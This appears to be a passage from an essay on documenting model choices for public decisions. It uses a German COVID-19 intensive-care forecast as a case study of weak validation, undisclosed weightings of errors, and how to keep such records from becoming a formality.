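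Klüsener, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting intensive care unit demand during the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe an early version. It simulates 16.6 million people, a fifth of the population, in 401 districts. A person's risk of infection depends mostly on how many people are infectious in the same district and partly on how many are in districts linked to it by commuters. Some of the infected later need intensive care, with a probability that depends on their age. The average number of people whom one infected person infects in region $s$ and week $t$ is

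$$R_{s,t} = 3.5\,\mu_{s,t} ,$$

where 3.5 is the number without any countermeasures. The factor $\mu$ covers everything that changes it, including closures, masks and the weather.

The team tuned $\mu$ separately for each of 38 regions and each week until the simulated number of intensive-care patients matched the real one. For the first fifteen weeks, this meant 570 values. With so many adjustable values, a close match with the past is little evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

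The team had to assume future values for $\mu$. In one example, it simulated the two months from 2 November 2020, when a partial lockdown began. If $\mu$ had stayed the same, COVID-19 patients in most federal states would have needed more intensive-care beds than existed. If it had fallen by 40 per cent, they would have needed less than a quarter of the beds in most states. The second scenario fitted the actual numbers reasonably well, and the team took this as a sign that the lockdown had reduced contacts by up to 40 per cent. This is a weak test of the model, because if a scenario with a 20 per cent fall had fitted instead, the team could have concluded that contacts had fallen by that amount.

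The table shows the record, filled in from these publications and the account by Kaminski and colleagues. "Not stated" means that none of them gives the information, though the ministries may have discussed some of it in private.

| Entry | German intensive-care forecast |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help ministries decide whether to keep, tighten or relax restrictions so that intensive care would not be overloaded |
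| Differences from tested conditions | New restrictions and the first winter of the pandemic, later also vaccines and new variants. How the team adapted the model to the later changes: not stated |
| Tests | Tuning to past patient numbers, checks on the commuter data, a run with twice as many initial infections, scenarios compared with later patient numbers. Average error of the weekly forecasts: not stated |
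| Simple comparison model | Not stated |
| Weight of a missed overload against needless restrictions | Not stated |
| Weight of contestability | Not stated, though the team published its code and data |
| Who set the weights | Not stated |
| What would reopen the choice | Not stated |

The missing comparison would have been feasible. *COVID-19* (Ritter, Ott and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple statistical model that predicts the load on intensive care from reported infections. In Austria, a consortium working for the government combined three independent models in its weekly forecasts, ranging from a detailed simulation of individuals to a very simple model. Germany also had a second project, SPoCK, led, according to BiB, by the Robert Koch Institute and the German association for intensive-care medicine. *Retrospektive Evaluation eines Prognosemodells für die Bettenbelegung durch COVID-19-Patientinnen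 und -Patienten* (Grodd, Rissom and colleagues) later evaluated a German forecast of intensive-care bed occupancy, but apparently not this one.

A comparison might well have favoured different models for different purposes. A simple model may predict well how many patients will need intensive care within a week or two, because most of them are already infected. But it cannot show what would happen over two months if one state relaxed its rules and its neighbours didn't.

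Klüsener and colleagues don't state how they weighed the two kinds of error, but one of their choices depends on it. Patients with other illnesses typically occupied between 50 and 65 per cent of the 32,691 beds. The team assumed 65 per cent and warned that things could become critical once COVID-19 patients needed the other 35 per cent, or about 11,400 beds. Had they assumed 50 per cent, the limit would have been about 16,300 beds. If the number of patients doubles every ten days, it reaches the lower limit about five days earlier, which gives hospitals more time to prepare but also leads to more unnecessary warnings. Choosing the lower limit was probably sensible, but it required weighing overcrowded hospitals against closed schools, and modellers seem to have made that judgement.

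A clear first entry might also have eased the scientists' worry that politicians would read the results like a weather forecast. HLRS itself called the model a COVID "weather report", which didn't help. Unlike a forecast of what will happen, these scenarios show what would happen for a given $\mu$, which depends partly on what the government does after reading them.

### Whether the record becomes a formality

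Officials who have to fill in a form every week may soon do it by rote, copying last week's entries or writing that the model has undergone appropriate testing. A completed form can even make things worse if officials use it to avoid responsibility, as others did with the supposedly complex vaccine algorithm.

One defence is to ask for entries specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the model's forecasts two weeks ahead were off by 8 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for the simple model", rather than "we validated the model thoroughly". Publishing the record also helps, because opposition politicians, hospital managers and restaurant owners have a motive to look for mistakes in it.

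The last entry should contain a number and name the person who has to act on it. For example, a ministry could promise to review the choice of model if the actual number of patients falls outside the forecast range in at least three of six weeks. If the range is right nine times out of ten and the weeks are independent, the probability of this happening by chance is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{6}\binom{6}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{6-k} \approx 0.016 ,$$

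or 1.6 per cent. Errors in successive weeks tend to go together, so false alarms would be more common than this, but probably still rare enough for the ministry to take each one seriously. The rule works only if the modellers give a range. Klüsener and colleagues showed the average of ten runs for each scenario and left a proper treatment of statistical uncertainty for later.

Much of the record can be prepared before a crisis, so that modellers have less paperwork when they are rewriting their code under pressure. From November 2021 to October 2024, HLRS ran a project on what a computing centre must prepare to help authorities quickly in an emergency. A government could also prepare the weights in advance, for example by asking a citizens' jury how many weeks of needless closures it would accept to avoid one week of overcrowded intensive care.

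Assessors also shouldn't keep such a record for every model. If one model is at least as good as the other in every respect anyone cares about, a sentence is enough.

An institute can check whether the practice has become a formality by counting, after a few years, how many records led someone to change a model, correct a weight or reopen a choice. If none of fifty records did, the institute should suspect that people are filling them in without thinking, and either change the form or drop it. An honest record does not prevent a bad choice, since a ministry can openly give too little weight to the people its errors harm, but those people can then see the weight and argue that it should be higher.
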